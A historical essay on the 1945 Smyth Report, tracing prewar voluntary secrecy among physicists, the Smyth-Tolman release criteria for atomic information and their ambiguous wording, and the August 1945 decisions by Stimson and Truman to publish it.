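# The Smyth Report of 1945 and the planned declassification of secret science

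## What was secret in 1945, and why silence could not last

The Smyth Report is the official account of how the United States built the atomic bomb. Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist who had sat on the project's early committees, wrote it under the formal title *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*. The US Army released it in August 1945, within a week of the bombing of Hiroshima. Smyth followed written rules about what he could disclose. American officials have released nuclear information under rules ever since, faster in some decades than in others. The arguments about what to release go back to 1939, when physicists first tried to keep their own discoveries quiet.

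### The bomb project and the people in it

A neutron that strikes the nucleus of a uranium atom can split it. This splitting, called fission, releases energy and a few more neutrons, which can split other nuclei in a chain reaction. According to the US Department of Energy's history of the wartime project, a controlled chain reaction gives heat and power, while an unchecked one can produce a huge explosion.

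A bomb needs a fissile material, one that can sustain an unchecked chain reaction, and the Americans produced two, uranium-235 and plutonium. Natural uranium contains a little uranium-235 mixed with far more of the heavier uranium-238. Reactors make plutonium from uranium-238. The Army's bomb programme, the Manhattan Project, had three main installations. The Princeton Alumni Weekly describes the Clinton Engineer Works at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which separated uranium-235, and the Hanford Engineer Works in Washington State, which made plutonium in reactors. The laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the bombs.

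President Harry Truman (1945), in the *White House Press Release on Hiroshima*, said that 125,000 people were employed at the peak of construction and that "few know what they have been producing." The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, found the exact peak, 125,310, in a once-secret personnel report. The peak understates how many people took part, because workers quit or lost their jobs throughout the war. At Hanford, a fifth of the construction workers turned over every month. Wellerstein estimates that about half a million people, or one American in 250, had worked on the bomb by August 1945. Most knew only their own part of the work, but more than 560,000 had left the payroll by the end of 1946, and they took that knowledge with them.

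### The physicists' own secrecy

Nuclear secrecy began without any government order. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis to England, saw in the 1930s that a chain reaction might release the energy of the nucleus. By 1935 he was urging colleagues to show sensitive results only to physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Spencer Weart used letters and interviews to reconstruct what followed in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). The British thought Szilard's chain reaction would not work and that secrecy was alien to science. When news of fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilard tried again with Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who answered "Nuts!"

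By mid-March the Columbia physicists had found that fission does release neutrons, and German troops had marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Fermi gave way to the majority and asked the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to hold the group's papers. Szilard's circle then proposed to the French that physicists keep submitting papers, so that nobody lost credit for being first, but that journals delay printing them. Manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Leading British physicists promised their support. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who was visiting the United States, doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts, but he went along.

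The scheme failed in Paris. Frédéric Joliot's team had already published its own evidence that fission releases neutrons, and it had several reasons to keep publishing. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle. He could hardly believe that every laboratory would keep to the pact, and whoever broke it would take the credit and the research money. Copies passed around four countries would probably reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. An American science news service had also wrongly reported that a Washington laboratory had got the French result first, so the secret seemed to be out already. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, attributed the refusal to a single letter in the *Physical Review*. Weart's longer list is more convincing because it draws on the cables and the French team's recollections.

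The plan to withhold fission results from publication failed because one group, Joliot's, refused to take part. It published its estimate of the number of neutrons per fission on 22 April 1939. Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research programmes followed.

The second attempt went better. In 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons and found that a reactor could use it as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons down. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the value, but it stayed unpublished after George Pegram, the senior physicist at Columbia, finally asked him to keep it quiet. German physicists later measured carbon's absorption wrongly, gave carbon up and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Weart thinks publication might conceivably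 have changed the course of the war. Nobody can check this, but it is a strong argument for having withheld the value.

Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin turned these private favours into the first working system for withholding nuclear science. Smyth dates his proposal to April 1940 and Weart to about the beginning of June. Journal editors sent doubtful papers to Breit's committee, whose members read them by post, let the harmless ones through and held the rest. Breit told the editors that he expected the held papers to appear eventually, with their original dates and a note about their authors' public spirit. The system was voluntary throughout. It could work because few people had to agree (nearly all important American physics papers passed through the office of one editor, John Tate of the *Physical Review*) and because German troops were overrunning France while Breit wrote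 his letters.

### "Absolute secrecy"

The Army took over the work in June 1942. President Franklin Roosevelt had agreed to the transfer that March in a note to Vannevar Bush, the head of the government's wartime research office, on the condition that the War Department make "adequate provision for absolute secrecy" (*Roosevelt's Memo to Bush*, 1942). He did not define the phrase, and the people running the project came to read it as a duty to hide even the fact that a secret project existed (Wellerstein, *Documents from Restricted Data*).

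General Leslie Groves, the officer in charge, divided the work into compartments, so that people learned only what their own jobs required. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, sought a compromise that would let his scientists talk to one another. Every worker signed a pledge of silence, according to the Nuclear Museum, and censors read letters home. The project was also kept secret from Congress because, Wellerstein explains, congressmen could stop it by cutting the money or forcing a public debate, whereas German knowledge of it probably could not.

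Classified information still reached unauthorised people in over 1,500 cases, according to the project's official history, as reported in *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (Federation of American Scientists, 2014). Most seem to have been careless talk. In 1943 investigators looked into several Protestant clergymen in the South who had preached on the devastating energy of uranium-235, and traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. The official historians thought that the threat of punishment did less to keep people quiet than patriotism, loyalty to the men at the front, and the wish to keep the enemy ignorant and then surprise him. Much of that motivation would disappear when the war ended.

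Outsiders could also work out secrets for themselves. *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of reactions to the discovery, describes the prospect of a bomb as common knowledge in 1939. Seven Indian scientists who toured the United States early in 1945 asked to see the uranium plant in Tennessee. Alarmed security officers looked for a leak, but the visitors insisted they had deduced the plant's purpose, as any technical person might.

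### Four layers of knowledge

No single secret made the bomb possible. Weart lists nine discoveries that led to it, five of which had been published by the spring of 1939. American knowledge of the bomb in 1945 falls into four layers, which differ in how easily they spread and how much they help a rival.

1. That the thing can be done. In 1939 Fermi, Bohr and Joliot all doubted that anyone would soon build a fission bomb.
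2. Which routes work. Carbon's fitness for reactors belongs here, and so does the discovery that reactors can make plutonium. A rival who knows the route does not spend years on dead ends, as the Germans did.
3. The technical details: measurements, designs, the conditions under which a process runs.
4. The practical skill and materials needed to use the rest. This layer is made up of ore, factories and people who have run the factories, and nobody can print it in a book.

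*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, a US government study of March 1946, drew similar lines. Dean Acheson of the State Department chaired the committee behind it, and David Lilienthal led the committee's board of consultants. The report separated knowledge from physical facilities, and described knowledge as running from pure theory to "the intimate practical details of know-how". Lilienthal's board explained that theory alone would help another country by ruling out unworkable alternatives, settling some features of the design, and letting engineers work on several steps at once instead of one after another.

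The board declined to give a reliable figure for how much time that would save a rival, since the answer depended on what the rival already knew. It thought the saving might be about a year, or insignificant. Acheson's committee was a little bolder in the version of its report headed *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946). It judged that a nation able to build a bomb in five years might gain as much as a year from the limited set of facts that the United States would have to share in early talks on international control. The board thought that a rival with all the theory would still need a major programme lasting many years. These were informed guesses, made without access to Soviet laboratories, but they implied that most of the American lead lay in plants and experience, which publication could not give away.

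The first layer of secrecy, whether an atomic bomb could work, was lost when the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Arvin Quist, in *Declassifying Classified Information*, a chapter of his history of US classification, calls the explosion the first major declassification of atomic energy information, because other countries could now work towards a bomb "knowing that it can be achieved". He is plainly right, and no censor could have kept that secret once the bomb was used in public. He counts Nagasaki as another major declassification because it disclosed that plutonium works too, but that stretches the point, since an ordinary observer could not tell from the blast what the bomb contained. Truman's press release of 6 August gave a rough idea of the practical layer, including the two great plants and the more than 65,000 people still working in them.

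### How long could a monopoly last?

Two views of secrecy had formed before the first atomic bomb was dropped. One was that the United States and Britain could keep the field to themselves for years and would be safer for it. In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill (1944) recorded in *The Roosevelt-Churchill “Tube Alloys” Deal* (the title uses the British code name for the project) that the idea of informing the world, with a view to international control, "is not accepted". The matter was to remain "of the utmost secrecy", and the two countries would keep collaborating after the war. The next spring, Groves (1945) argued along similar lines in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* that the United States would be much safer in the future if it "continues to lead" in atomic weapons. People could hold this view without believing that secrets last for ever,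 as long as they thought that a lead of some years was worth having and that publication would shorten it.

In July 1944 Bohr, who had escaped from occupied Denmark and was back in the United States, warned in a memorandum quoted by the Nuclear Museum that without an agreement on control, even a great advantage would be temporary and might be outweighed by "a perpetual menace to human security". Oppenheimer later recalled in The New York Review of Books that Bohr expected an arms race and thought the bomb would become easier for other nations to build within ten or twenty years. Bohr believed that effective control required a very open world. He met both Roosevelt and Churchill but persuaded neither, and in their September agreement they ordered enquiries into his activities.

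In June 1945, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory made the case in more practical terms in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). One of them was Szilard, who had tried to organise the silence six years earlier. They wrote that the British knew as much of the basic science as the Americans did, that the French could catch up quickly, and that Soviet physicists had understood the main facts by 1940 and could retrace the rest within a few years. In peacetime, the project's own scientists would scatter to universities and carry on with closely related work. The seven concluded that it would be "foolish to hope" that secrecy could protect the country "for more than a few years". They guessed that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level.

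The Franck committee still saw some value in secrecy. Its members argued that if international control was out of reach, the United States should delay revealing the bomb, so that rivals would have to work without knowing that the "thing does work". They disagreed with Groves about how much time silence could gain and what the country should do with it. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, which is close to the Chicago guess. Soviet spies had helped, so the date does not show how long the science alone would have taken.

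Some of the men closest to the project wanted to keep some information about it secret and make some public. In the same week as the Roosevelt–Churchill agreement, Bush and his deputy, James Conant, wrote to the Secretary of War that once the bomb had been used it would be "essential to release to the public information about these bombs", in the form of a fairly detailed history. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Energy and the Public's Right to Know* reprints the passage. Smyth's account grew out of that idea.

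### Facts and documents

Carrying it out meant lifting secrecy piece by piece, and the terms for doing so matter for what came later. *Introduction to Classification* defines classifying information as giving it a designation such as "Secret" and then restricting access to it. Declassification lifts that restriction. Both decisions apply first to information and then to documents. Quist explains that officials decide which facts are secret before they mark the documents that contain them.

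A fact can be declassified separately from the documents that contain it. Declassifying a fact takes one decision, and from then on anyone may state it. Quist describes the Hiroshima decision as declassifying the fact that enriched uranium can make a fission bomb. Declassifying a document requires someone to read it. A laboratory report may contain forty facts that are now public and one that is still secret, and the report stays classified until a reviewer removes that one. In the American system, only government employees may declassify information, but designated contractor staff may clear documents by following official guidance. An archive can withdraw a document after releasing it, but people who have read it will still know the facts it contained.

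Some of the papers that physicists held back during the war stayed unpublished even after the facts in them were public. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) follows two of them, in which Glenn Seaborg, another member of the Franck committee, and his colleagues reported the discovery of plutonium. They had sent the papers to the *Physical Review* in January and March 1941. By March 1946 the existence of plutonium had been public for seven months, but the papers still had not appeared. Tate now wanted to print them, along with other withheld papers, and judged that they contained nothing the Smyth Report had not already indicated.

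Edward Condon, the president of the American Physical Society, agreed that more delay would only harm research. But he was nervous about what he called "spy scare hysteria", and he sent Tate to Richard Tolman, who had just chaired the Army's committee on declassification. Tolman replied that the papers belonged to their authors and that no law required anyone to ask permission. (Congress created Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear secrets, only later that year.) He advised Tate to ask anyway, since a few items might still need to be removed. It is not known whether Tate asked. Both plutonium papers appeared in the April 1946 issue, five years after submission.

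## 1944 to July 1945: writing the report and the rules for what it could say

In the autumn of 1943, Smyth discussed a public account of the project with Arthur Compton, who directed its laboratory in Chicago. Shortly afterwards he raised it with Conant, Bush's deputy, who had been thinking along the same lines. In March 1944 Bush and Conant corresponded about the idea, it reached Groves, and Smyth got the job of writing the account. Smyth recorded his own part of this chronology in 1962 in *Publication of the "Smyth Report"*, adding that the same idea had doubtless occurred to many others on the project.

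### Why they wanted a report

Americans would soon have to decide who should control atomic energy at home and whether to share control of it abroad, and Bush and Conant wanted them to have the facts they needed to decide sensibly. Wellerstein (2017), in *The Smyth Report*, calls this the scientists' argument. Smyth made it in his preface, writing that ultimate responsibility for the nation's policy "rests on its citizens". He did not expect the average citizen to follow the physics, so he wrote for engineers and scientists and counted on them to explain the bomb to everyone else.

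Groves wanted an official account to set the limits of what the half-million people who had worked on the bomb could discuss once the United States had used it. They could talk about their own contribution if the account included it. Otherwise, they were to assume that it was still secret and that the Espionage Act applied. Groves had learned at Hanford that a total ban on news works badly. He had tried to keep the site out of the local newspapers entirely, but found that reporters who got nothing from him uncovered a good deal themselves, while those who got a small official story tended to be satisfied with it.

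Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, recorded the same reasoning in his diary on 1 August 1945 (transcribed in Ptak 2008). He and his advisers would all have preferred to issue nothing, but they could not be sure that scientists would refrain from making "reckless statements". Groves, "a very conservative man", had therefore concluded that a careful official statement was "the lesser evil" and might "take the stage away from the others".

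Smyth found it interesting that people who wanted to release as much as possible and people who wanted to release as little as possible both ended up supporting an extensive official report. Their aims were compatible, though Groves's purpose required more detail than one might expect, because a page of generalities would not have told a chemist at Oak Ridge what he could say to his former professor.

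Jimena Canales, a historian of science, proposed another motive in The Atlantic in 2017. She argued that officials presented the bomb as a triumph of physics so that nobody would associate it with the poison gas of the First World War. Wellerstein disagrees, and his case is stronger. He has found nothing in the archives that links the report to this worry. Groves did fight reports of radiation sickness among the Japanese, which might have made the bomb look like a gas weapon, but those reports came in late August 1945, and Smyth's text was final by 31 July.

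### 1944, not 1945

Groves sent Smyth a formal letter about the report in April 1944, and in May the Military Policy Committee, which governed the project, approved both the report and its author. Smyth sent Groves an outline and a rough draft in August. He was already writing the history by September, when Bush and Conant told Stimson that a fairly detailed one would be essential. Graham (2025), in *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup*, an article for Princeton alumni, dates the assignment to a meeting Bush called with Smyth in Washington in early 1945, which is about a year too late. Smyth wrote most of the text in early 1945, which may explain the mistake.

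Graham also describes the book as an intelligence operation, which is partly fair because Groves hoped to protect secrets by publishing it. Graham's description of it as a misinformation campaign is unfair. Smyth's orders limited what he could include but did not require him to print anything false, and Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, objected in a letter printed with Graham's article that the report's information was accurate.

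### The publicity plan

In 1944 the project's leaders began to worry about what they called the "Interim", the period between the first use of the bomb and the laws and treaties that would govern it. They set up a public relations programme with two parts, a series of press releases and the administrative and scientific history that became the Smyth Report. They thought that releasing selected information would make the most sensitive parts easier to keep secret, according to *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, an account by OSTI, the Department of Energy's technical information office.

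They prepared for several outcomes, including an early end to the war. Arthur Page, an AT&T vice-president and a founder of corporate public relations, wrote the statement that Truman issued on the day Hiroshima was bombed. Stimson's statement of the same day, reproduced in the Nuclear Museum's *Stimson Press Release*, named scientists who had worked on the bomb and the places where they had worked on it.

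Groves also wanted a journalist. In April 1945 he asked the managing editor of The New York Times to lend him the paper's science writer, William Laurence, for the rest of the war, according to The Conversation's *How American journalists covered the first use of the atomic bomb*. Laurence went to Oak Ridge, where Groves told him the secret, and began writing press releases and news stories. The Army encouraged other newspapers to use his articles as sources or simply copy them. A new public relations office would handle later questions from reporters, officials and companies.

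Laurence's articles could supply the newspapers with material in the first days, but Groves needed Smyth's report so that project scientists would know whether they could mention a particular reaction in a lecture.

### A draft written to be cut

Smyth could give the report only part of his time because Princeton was short of physicists to teach Army and Navy trainees and he was still a consultant to the Chicago laboratory. He wrote in his office in the university's Palmer Laboratory, behind barred windows. A large safe blocked the door to the corridor, so visitors had to come through the next room, past an armed guard. Guards were on duty around the clock, and Graham reports that Smyth later told The New Yorker they "did keep people from interrupting me."

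Smyth's assignment required information from parts of the project that Groves had kept separate from one another. Oppenheimer, Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley and other project leaders received a letter asking them to give Smyth documents and advice about their parts of the work. According to the letter, the report was meant to give prompt recognition to people who had worked "so long and necessarily so anonymously".

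Smyth was to write a very complete draft and remove the secret material later, once someone had decided what was secret. This way he could get the history right before anyone had settled the rules, and the censors would have actual sentences to judge. But until the cuts were made, the manuscript held many of the project's secrets in one place.

On 1 February 1945 Smyth sent Oppenheimer a first draft of his account of Los Alamos, with a letter quoted in *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (Wellerstein, 2012). Although he would have no written rules for another three months, he had already left out nearly all the numerical values for physical constants, which he had originally intended to include. He doubted that they would add much and feared that they might force a complete revision before publication.

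Nobody at Los Alamos replied, and Smyth wrote again on 6 April. By then Groves and Conant had told him that Oppenheimer disliked the chapter, but not what was wrong with it. Smyth now knew that he would have to cut some critical remarks about the choice of site. He had expected to lose them, but had included them because he thought the draft should record that people held such opinions. He would also have to cut all discussion of ordnance, the work of turning fissile material into a weapon, except for a general statement of the problem, but he could keep the nuclear physics.

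Groves also wanted to drop the metallurgy and much of the chemistry, because an average scientist would find this work extremely difficult without supplies and materials that he could not get. Groves was asking what outsiders could find out for themselves. Secrecy gained little if they could easily repeat the work, but publishing work they could not repeat would give them something they had no other quick way of getting. Smyth told Oppenheimer that he was "not entirely clear how this criterion should be applied". He guessed that it meant losing the plutonium metallurgy and at least some of the chemistry, and planned to write a revised version and go through it with Groves and Conant.

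Oppenheimer answered on 14 April with a long list of corrections. Many concerned the history of implosion, the method used to set off the plutonium bomb, and nearly all of these applied to passages that the censors removed before publication.

Groves and Conant also asked for more names in the report. Wellerstein explains that Groves was again thinking about security, because scientists and contractors who felt overlooked might publicly claim credit after the war and reveal secrets in the process.

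### The three-part release test

Smyth and Tolman turned these instructions into written criteria. Conant approved the criteria, and Groves sent them to Smyth as orders in a letter of 21 May 1945. Wellerstein calls them the first declassification rules for the bomb. He dates their creation to April in one place, but elsewhere dates the earliest written version to 21 May. Both dates could be right, since Smyth had reported several of the same decisions in a letter of 6 April, before anyone had formally listed them.

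Quist, in *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information*, reprints the criteria. They have three numbered parts, which it is convenient to call value, prior knowledge and low risk, and each part offers two alternatives. In paraphrase, but with the original connectives, they run:

1. Value: (A) the information is important to a reasonable understanding of what the project as a whole had done, *or* (B) it is of true scientific interest and likely to be a real help to scientists in the United States; *and*
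2. Prior knowledge: (A) competent scientists generally know it already, *or* (B) they can deduce or guess it from what they know, once they also know that the project succeeded; *or*
3. Low risk: (A) it has no real bearing on the production of atomic bombs, *or* (B) a small group of competent scientists, 15 in all and at most five of them senior, could discover it in a well-equipped college laboratory within a year.

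A separate rule excluded information about the actual construction of a bomb.

The imaginary group of 15 cleverly replaced the vague question of whether something was a secret with an estimate of how much work it would take an outsider to find out. That work was modest compared with the Manhattan Project. The college laboratory mattered as much as the number of people, because it made Groves's worry about unavailable materials part of the rule. Such a laboratory would have had good instruments but no plutonium, so a discovery that depended on handling plutonium failed the test however able the 15 were.

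A weakness of the benchmark is that a foreign government could put far more than 15 scientists on a problem, so information that failed the test might still take it only a year to work out. Also, no one assembled a group of 15, so Smyth and Tolman had to imagine what it could do.

After the war, a real group came fairly close to the imaginary one. Mark Goodman, whose father was its youngest member, describes it in another letter printed with Graham's article. A small team of physicists at the University of Pennsylvania, who had worked on radar and sonar but not on the bomb, held seminars on the physics behind the Smyth Report and turned their notes into a book. They submitted it in 1946, but security concerns delayed it until 1948, and they agreed to drop their discussion of implosion, which was still one of the project's most sensitive secrets. They had Smyth's book to start from, so they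 were not a clean test of the benchmark, but they had reached a subject that the 1945 rules prohibited.

### "And" and "or"

Quist says a piece of information had to pass all three parts, meeting at least one condition in each. On his reading, a censor could stop a passage for failing any one part. A useful and widely known fact would stay out if it had a real bearing on bombs and was too hard for the 15 scientists to work out.

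The printed connectives suggest something looser. There is an "and" after value and an "or" after prior knowledge, and the ordinary way to read that is that information needed value plus either of the other two. A useful passage would then go in unless it failed on both prior knowledge and low risk. Wellerstein also treats these as alternatives when he writes that anything in the report had to be already known, pretty obvious, or without real bearing on bomb production. (In formal logic, "and" usually binds more tightly than "or", so that low risk would be enough by itself. That would have let Smyth publish any harmless triviality, and it is hard to believe that anybody meant it.)

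The finished report fits the looser reading better. Smyth included plenty of the project's administrative history, such as who sat on which committee in 1941, which helps a reader understand the project but has no bearing on how to make a bomb. No outside physicist knew this history or could have deduced it from published science, so on Quist's reading Smyth should have left it out. Groves, in the foreword reproduced in the Nuclear Museum's *Smyth Report*, saw "no reason" to keep it from the public. The separate rule about bomb construction also supports the looser reading. If everything in the report had to be low risk, very little about construction could have passed, and Smyth and Tolman would hardly have needed another rule to exclude it.

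Quist may still be right about what they intended. His only citation for the criteria is the Army's official history, which quotes Groves's letter, so he was interpreting much the same words as everyone else. The rules may also have covered only technical information, in which case the committees of 1941 are not evidence either way.

### Five cases

The table applies both readings to five kinds of information.

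| Information | Value | Prior knowledge | Low risk | Quist's reading: all three parts | Looser reading: value plus one other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic fission physics | Yes | Yes | Yes | Release | Release |
| Which production methods succeeded | Yes | Arguable | Doubtful | Probably withhold | Arguable |
| Plutonium metallurgy | Yes | No | No | Withhold | Withhold |
| Bomb assembly | – | – | – | Excluded by the separate rule | Excluded by the separate rule |
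| Reactor "poisoning" | Yes | Arguable | Doubtful | Probably withhold | Arguable |

By Smyth's account, scientists around the world knew the principles of fission before the American project got under way in 1940, and even expected that plutonium would form from uranium-238 and undergo fission much as uranium-235 does. A college laboratory could have repeated much of the experimental work. Precise measurements were harder to reproduce, as the carbon value of 1940 had shown, and Smyth had already removed most of the numbers.

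Plutonium metallurgy just as clearly did not meet the rules for release. It was certainly of scientific interest, but plutonium was a new element and outsiders had no metal to study, so they could not know its properties or discover them in a college laboratory.

The censors had to judge whether the report could say which production methods had succeeded. Physicists had understood the principles of all the project's methods for separating uranium-235 before the work began, but they could not tell from those principles which methods would work in a factory. They could learn from the news of Hiroshima only that at least one had. A lenient censor could argue that a competent scientist would guess the rest, while a strict one could reply that the scientist could list the candidates without knowing which had succeeded. It is harder still to argue that disclosure carried little risk, since 15 people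 in a college laboratory cannot find out whether an industrial plant will run. Smyth's censors were lenient. The report's chapter on gaseous diffusion, one of the separation methods used at Oak Ridge, explains the basic principle but omits the special barriers that made it work. The decision to reveal which methods had succeeded was probably the most consequential judgement in the whole exercise, because it spared rivals some dead ends.

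The separate rule settled the question of bomb assembly without the test, but someone still had to decide what counted as assembly. In April Smyth had understood that he could state the problem but not describe the approaches to solving it. The published chapter keeps roughly to that limit. Wellerstein finds in it a very basic discussion of design issues, an extremely vague statement about the simpler of the two bomb designs, and nothing about implosion.

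Reactor "poisoning" is the borderline case. A running reactor builds up fission products, some of which absorb neutrons that the chain reaction needs. One of them, a form of xenon, absorbed so many that it nearly prevented the Hanford plant from operating. In 1962 Smyth cited this as a major secret that his report had kept. He said it was of enormous value to bomb-makers but of little importance to anyone trying to understand the project as a whole. If he was right, it failed the first alternative under value and could pass only as a matter of scientific interest. The specific finding about xenon also failed on prior knowledge and low risk, because outsiders had not published it and a college had no large reactor in which to notice it.

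A good physicist could guess that fission products might absorb some neutrons, and on the looser reading that would be enough to allow the general idea into the report. Tolman's review did let through one sentence alluding to the effect, which Groves later had removed from the Princeton edition. Smyth was therefore right that he had kept the details about xenon secret, but the first edition did contain a hint. The test gives different results for the general claim that fission products can poison a reactor and the specific claim that xenon nearly stopped Hanford, and the criteria don't specify how detailed a description the censor should use.

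According to Wellerstein, officials changed the wording of the rules as late as 31 July, from "can be deduced" to "will surely be deduced", apparently because someone had noticed that the standard was too loose. The new phrase would have made both the production methods and the poisoning sentence harder to justify including, but the text was already final, so the change probably had little effect.

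### Tolman's review

Groves and Conant read Smyth's drafts and thought they were too technical, named too few people and focused too much on Los Alamos. Smyth revised the text, and Groves passed it to Tolman. Tolman went through it with two physicists who were his technical aides, Paul Fine of the University of Texas and William Shurcliff of Harvard. They had to edit and censor it at the same time. Tolman checked each paragraph to make sure Smyth's orders justified everything in it, and the three finished their changes in July 1945.

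Tolman and Smyth wrote the rules and were also the last people to check the text against them. They knew better than anyone what the rules meant, which helps when the wording is ambiguous, but they were unlikely to see a gap in their own criteria. Independent readers might have caught what they missed, and Groves did send the manuscript to senior people on the project. Couriers delivered the copies and brought them back with a written report from each reader.

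Some of the major participants can hardly have reviewed the report thoroughly, although Quist says they did. They were trying to finish a bomb, and a few had only days or even hours to read a manuscript of about two hundred pages. Many simply signed a statement that they were content with it. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who ran the Manhattan District under Groves, sent detailed comments, mostly about how the report divided credit among people and organisations. He also wanted Smyth to get full credit for the report, and a statement that the Army had no responsibility for it beyond asking him to write it. Smyth got the credit, but the Army never issued the statement.

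Meanwhile Smyth had been looking for a printer. In June he asked Datus Smith, the director of Princeton University Press, whether the government could rent the press's plant for two weeks to print 5,000 copies of a top secret work. Smith said it sounded crazy to print so many copies of a secret. According to Graham, Smyth replied that the work might be "Top Secret one day and in newspaper headlines the next," but Smith turned him down.

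Groves brought typists with security clearances from Oak Ridge to Washington to prepare the final copy. Smyth had dated his preface 1 July 1945, and had written the whole report without knowing whether it would be published. It still needed British consent and Truman's approval.

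## August 1945: the decision to publish, and what the report told and left out

On 1 August 1945, five days before the bombing of Hiroshima, Stimson had a draft of about two hundred pages and no time to read it. He went over an outline with Groves and two civilian assistants, George Harrison and Harvey Bundy, looked at the rules Smyth had followed, and put off the decision until the next day. In the diary entry that Ptak transcribes, Stimson called himself "very doubtful" about publishing anything, but "much influenced" by Groves's support for it.

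### The meeting of 2 August

Nine men met in Stimson's office the next day and argued for two hours. Stimson brought Harrison, Bundy and his military aide, Colonel William Kyle, who took notes. Groves, Conant and Tolman represented the project. James Chadwick, the physicist who led the British scientists working on the bomb, came with Roger Makins of the British Embassy. Wellerstein, who found Kyle's notes in the archives, describes sharp arguments on both sides and strong resistance from the British.

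Groves and Conant wanted to publish for different reasons, but at this meeting they both had to persuade Stimson that the text would give the Soviet Union no vital secrets.

Stimson had already been considering what to tell the Soviets. On 4 July he chaired the Combined Policy Committee (1945), through which the United States, Britain and Canada managed their joint work, and explained the advice he had given Truman for the coming Potsdam conference. If the talks with Stalin went well, Truman could say that the Americans were working on an atomic weapon, had made good progress and would soon try to use it. If Stalin pressed for more, Truman could decline to say more for the time being. Stimson had thought a few sentences were enough for Stalin in July, which helps explain why he hesitated over publishing a whole book in August.

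As Smyth explained in 1962, any great industrial country could eventually build a bomb, so secrecy could affect only how soon it did. The value of a delay depended on how other countries would behave towards the United States after the war, which a closer reading of the manuscript could not have shown. Stimson had to guess at this in August 1945, when the Soviet Union was still an ally.

The British were there because they could veto publication. Roosevelt and Churchill had signed an agreement at Quebec in August 1943 that required each country to get the other's consent before using an atomic weapon against anyone else. Britain had given that consent at the 4 July meeting. The Quebec Agreement also barred each government from passing information to third parties without the other's consent, and publishing a book would make the information available to everyone.

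Chadwick had not read the manuscript before the meeting, and he could not understand why the Americans wanted to publish such a report. He became alarmed when he read it. Groves and Conant met him again to discuss his concerns, and he gave way. He wrote that he was "now convinced" that the project's unusual nature demanded special treatment, and that a report "may well be necessary to maintain security of the really essential facts".

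This was Groves's argument for publication, and Chadwick seems to have accepted the report as a security measure. He conceded that some report was needed, which does not mean he thought this one was harmless. Groves used the letter in his memoirs, where it makes Chadwick appear to have been persuaded by good arguments. Wellerstein writes that the British "relented under pressure". Chadwick may have been both persuaded and pressured, since he was a guest on an American project and the Americans plainly wanted his signature.

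### Truman's decision

The final decision had to wait for Truman, who was returning from Potsdam and landed at Norfolk, Virginia, on the evening of Tuesday 7 August. Bush recalled in his memoirs, as summarised by Wellerstein, that he went to the White House on the morning of 9 August with Stimson, Conant, Groves, Harrison and James Byrnes, the Secretary of State. They gave Truman the arguments for and against. Truman leaned back, stared at the ceiling and said he regretted having to make decisions like this. After a pause he told them, "You will release the report; the meeting is adjourned."

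Truman gave his own account of the meeting on a diary page headed 10 August, transcribed by the Truman Library (1945). He put the meeting at 10:15 and added the Secretary of the Navy to the list of visitors. He wrote that he had ordered a press release for Sunday "because so many fake scientists were telling crazy tales about it".

Bush's date is almost certainly right. Truman's entry covers two days. He described the meeting and a few later visitors, then wrote a second heading, "Monday Friday, Aug 10th", and went on to Japan's offer to surrender, which reached Washington on the 10th. What he wrote above that heading should belong to an earlier day. He ended the entry by saying that he had given his radio address on Potsdam "tonight", but Vaccaro (1945) reported on 8 August, in *Truman Will Make Report on Conference*, that the address would be on Thursday evening, the 9th. Truman also mentioned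 a telephone call "later in the week", so he must have written at least some of the entry days afterwards and run the dates together.

Truman approved the report about twelve hours after the Nagasaki bombing, which took place late on the evening of 8 August, Washington time.

His remark about crazy tales probably referred to a claim The New York Times had carried on 8 August, from a scientist with some connection to the project, that Hiroshima would stay radioactive for seventy years. The claim was wrong, and Groves dealt harshly with the scientist. Stimson had predicted this kind of reckless statement a week earlier. In his diary, Truman gave the same reason for publishing that Groves had been giving for months, and did not mention citizens needing information to decide on policy.

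### A thousand copies and a missing title

The Army had already printed about 1,000 copies of the lithoprint edition at the Pentagon, and Groves kept them locked in his Washington office. After Truman's decision, the War Department gave them to the press. Radio stations could use the report from 9 p.m. on Saturday 11 August and newspapers could print it on Sunday the 12th, which is why histories give both days as the release date.

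The usual figure for the number of copies is 1,000, but it is uncertain. Michael Zinman, a collector whose letter appears with Graham's article, says that Arnold Kramish told him the Army printed three batches of 2,000, and that the figure of 1,000 began as a bibliographer's guess in 1976. The claim of three batches rests on Zinman's memory of what Kramish told him, so 1,000 remains the usual figure. Ptak's figure of 160,000 copies on 12 August is far too high for that day.

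Most copies of the report also came out without the title Smyth had intended, *Atomic Bombs*. They carried only its long, bureaucratic subtitle, which began "A General Account". The title would have revealed the secret to printers and clerks, so the Army left the space blank and had a rubber stamp made to add it at the last moment. In the rush, hardly anyone used the stamp. Wellerstein found a copy at the Library of Congress, one of those deposited for copyright, with the title stamped in bright red. Nobody could remember the subtitle, so people called the book the Smyth Report. Smyth found this both pleasing and embarrassing, because he had never been sure while writing that any author's name would appear.

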